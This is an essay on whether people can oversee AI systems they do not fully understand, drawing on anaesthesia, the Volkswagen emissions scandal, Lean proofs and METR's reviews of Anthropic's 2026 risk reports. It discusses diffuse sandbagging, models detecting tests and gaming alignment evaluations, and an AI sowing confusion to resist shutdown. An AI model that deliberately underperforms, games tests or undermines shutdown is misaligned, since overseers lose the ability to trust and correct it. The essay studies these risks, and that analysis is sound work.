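People can often control things they do not understand. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, although researchers still do not fully understand how these drugs make people unconscious. An anaesthetist can keep a patient safe by adjusting the dose, watching the oxygen level in the blood, and helping the patient breathe if it falls. Similarly, an automatic pause probably helped end the Flash Crash, even though nobody at the exchange knew what had caused the crash.

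The claim that overseers will miss harm they do not understand is therefore only partly true. The anaesthetist knows which measurements signal danger, and a brokerage knows that an enormous unwanted position is dangerous. Developers can likewise limit how much an agent spends or which computers it can reach.

Some harmful behaviour would stay within any such cap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers "diffuse sandbagging", where a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. Suppose a model runs 1,000 safety experiments and uses slightly too few trials in each to reveal a rare fault. It spends a normal amount, opens only permitted files and finishes on time. Somebody would notice the problem only if they knew what a good experiment would have looked like.

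The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their claim that control without alignment is enough. The sandbagging example supports this objection, because limiting a system's access does not help much when it can do harm by doing its permitted work badly.

External limits also need enough time to take effect. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that there will be enough, noting that people learned about the misbehaving agents of 2026 while these were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. That is a fair description of the incidents so far. But Anthropic had the records of its own incidents for months before searching them, so even agents that hide their traces badly can go unnoticed if nobody checks the records.

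Christiano said in a lecture that a more capable AI system could make warning signs harder to interpret by recruiting human allies or exploiting conflicts between people (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government tried to shut the system down, the public might not know whether AI, the government or a technology company had caused the trouble. Officials could have the power to switch off data centres and still lose time arguing about whether they should. Knight's staff faced much less confusion, yet they spent 45 minutes looking for a fault in a system they could have disconnected.

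### Systems that behave differently when someone checks them

Some language models can detect when they are being tested, and Christiano said that AI systems were already adjusting their behaviour to what they believed an evaluator wanted. By contrast, Knight's old code could not detect a test, and a patient's blood oxygen does not change to mislead the anaesthetist.

This has some precedent. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised the pattern of an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions while driving cars on ordinary roads, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015.

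Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, but a model can learn to pass tests without anyone intending it. Suppose 10 of 100 versions of a model have a harmful habit, and a test detects nine of them. If the developer discards those nine, one of the remaining 91 versions is harmful. If the developer instead retrains the nine until they pass, and three of them pass while keeping the habit, four of the 100 versions are harmful and the test detects none of them.

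In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report.

Checking the product in ordinary use worked on Volkswagen. AI companies can do this too, and many faults have come to light that way. A researcher could follow a Volkswagen for weeks while it did only a little extra damage, but watching a highly capable AI system in use would be much riskier if a single failure could be severe.

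### Harm that nobody can undo

People could repair much of the damage in the earlier cases. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the Flash Crash, and OpenAI restored the previous version of ChatGPT in about a day. A company cannot recover a secret in this way, so if somebody copies a model's weights, improving security afterwards does not retrieve the copy.

Christiano thinks AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still developing quickly, and the companies could then not slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Anthropic's risk report considers reversible and irreversible threats separately.

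A low failure rate means something different when one failure is final. Suppose each of five companies has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster that nobody can undo. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 40%

People could expect one accident every 20 years on average, and could learn from each if they were able to repair the damage. The calculation assumes that the companies' risks are independent and constant, but the risk could fall as companies learn or rise as their models become more capable.

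The 1% figure is invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such estimates. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because the true risk may be zero, and further research could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements later resolved the uncertainty.

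Astronomers agree on how to measure an orbit, but Cotra writes that AI researchers have no agreed way to measure how likely stronger AI systems are to work against human control. Without one, evidence that reassures one side may not convince the other, which may suspect that the model passed a test only because it recognised it was being tested.

### Asking AI to supply the missing understanding

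AI might restore some of the understanding people have lost. People already use models to explain unfamiliar code, and interpretability tools that are themselves language models have helped find real faults. In July 2023, OpenAI said that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves. It announced a team to solve the problem within four years, partly by building an AI system to do alignment research. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, but the idea of handing alignment research to AI persisted.

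Patel reports that Christiano expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few model generations. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he too hopes that AI systems will work out a solution.

Overseers would then depend on the systems they are supposed to oversee. This is less circular if people can check answers they could not have found themselves. For example, finding the two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 is tedious by hand, but if an untrustworthy stranger suggests 83 and 97, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying them.

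### Proofs that people can trust without understanding

Machine-checked mathematics is the best case for trusting AI's work without understanding it. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that mathematicians calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, they are:

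determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For a grid of 20 rows and 20 columns, the determinant and the permanent each have about 2.4 × 10^18 terms when written out in full. The determinant's minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can calculate the determinant in several thousand steps. Aaronson describes proofs that the permanent has no comparable shortcut over ordinary numbers. No fixed power of the grid's size is an upper limit on the number of additions and multiplications needed for every grid.

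Aaronson reports that both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. A persuasive explanation cannot get a bad step accepted, and the check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

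A mathematician can therefore rely on the result without following the proof, but she still has to understand what was proved. Suppose somebody wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. The proof is easy, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept it, although it proves nothing about primes. People still have to check the definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

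Proofs have an exact standard of correctness because mathematicians can state completely what they want to prove and agree on which steps are allowed. Nobody can do this for a claim such as "this agent will never mislead its overseers". It would need a definition of misleading that covered every conversation, and a description of all the people and computers the agent might deal with. In Mythos 5's break-in, for example, the fault lay partly in how the model weighed evidence that its surroundings were real, and there is no exact rule for how much evidence should have been enough.

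Ordinary software falls in between. Programmers can prove that a payment program never sends the same payment twice, given certain assumptions about the bank's systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor include such proofs among their methods of control. Researchers can also prove narrow facts about some neural networks, for example, that an image classifier gives the same answer when the pixels change slightly. These proofs are useful when someone can write down the requirement, but much of what people want from an AI agent is hard to write down.

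STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting to come with a video of an author explaining the work. The programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but the organisers want more than a correct result. They want somebody to have what Naur would call the theory of the paper, which a researcher needs to see where else its ideas apply. A video is a fairly weak test, because an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote. Unexpected questions from an expert would be harder to prepare for.

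### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies have no equivalent of Lean for a model's behaviour, so they have to argue for safety from tests, experience and judgement. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm. It thought it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and it expected its safeguards to prevent catastrophe in most of the remaining cases.

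According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report itself, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, up from "very low" in its previous report. The commentary also notes that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

METR's staff assessed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

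METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

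METR's agreement supports Anthropic's conclusion about the models of July 2026 but gives little reason to expect the same conclusion about more capable ones. The agreement rests on what those models were unable to do, and it doesn't show whether they would avoid causing harm if they could.

METR had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's February report, in which the company argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR instead based its agreement on later evidence, including its own tests.

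In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. That is a reasonable commercial motive, but it means outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

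METR's access has improved. According to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and that the company would have no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

Gyges argues that METR still cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. Oversight requires the power to intervene as well as access, and he is right that METR lacks that power, because it cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model. But he undervalues inspection. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence even when the company could have vetoed the review, and that gives customers and legislators information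 they would not otherwise have, although they would have to act on it themselves.
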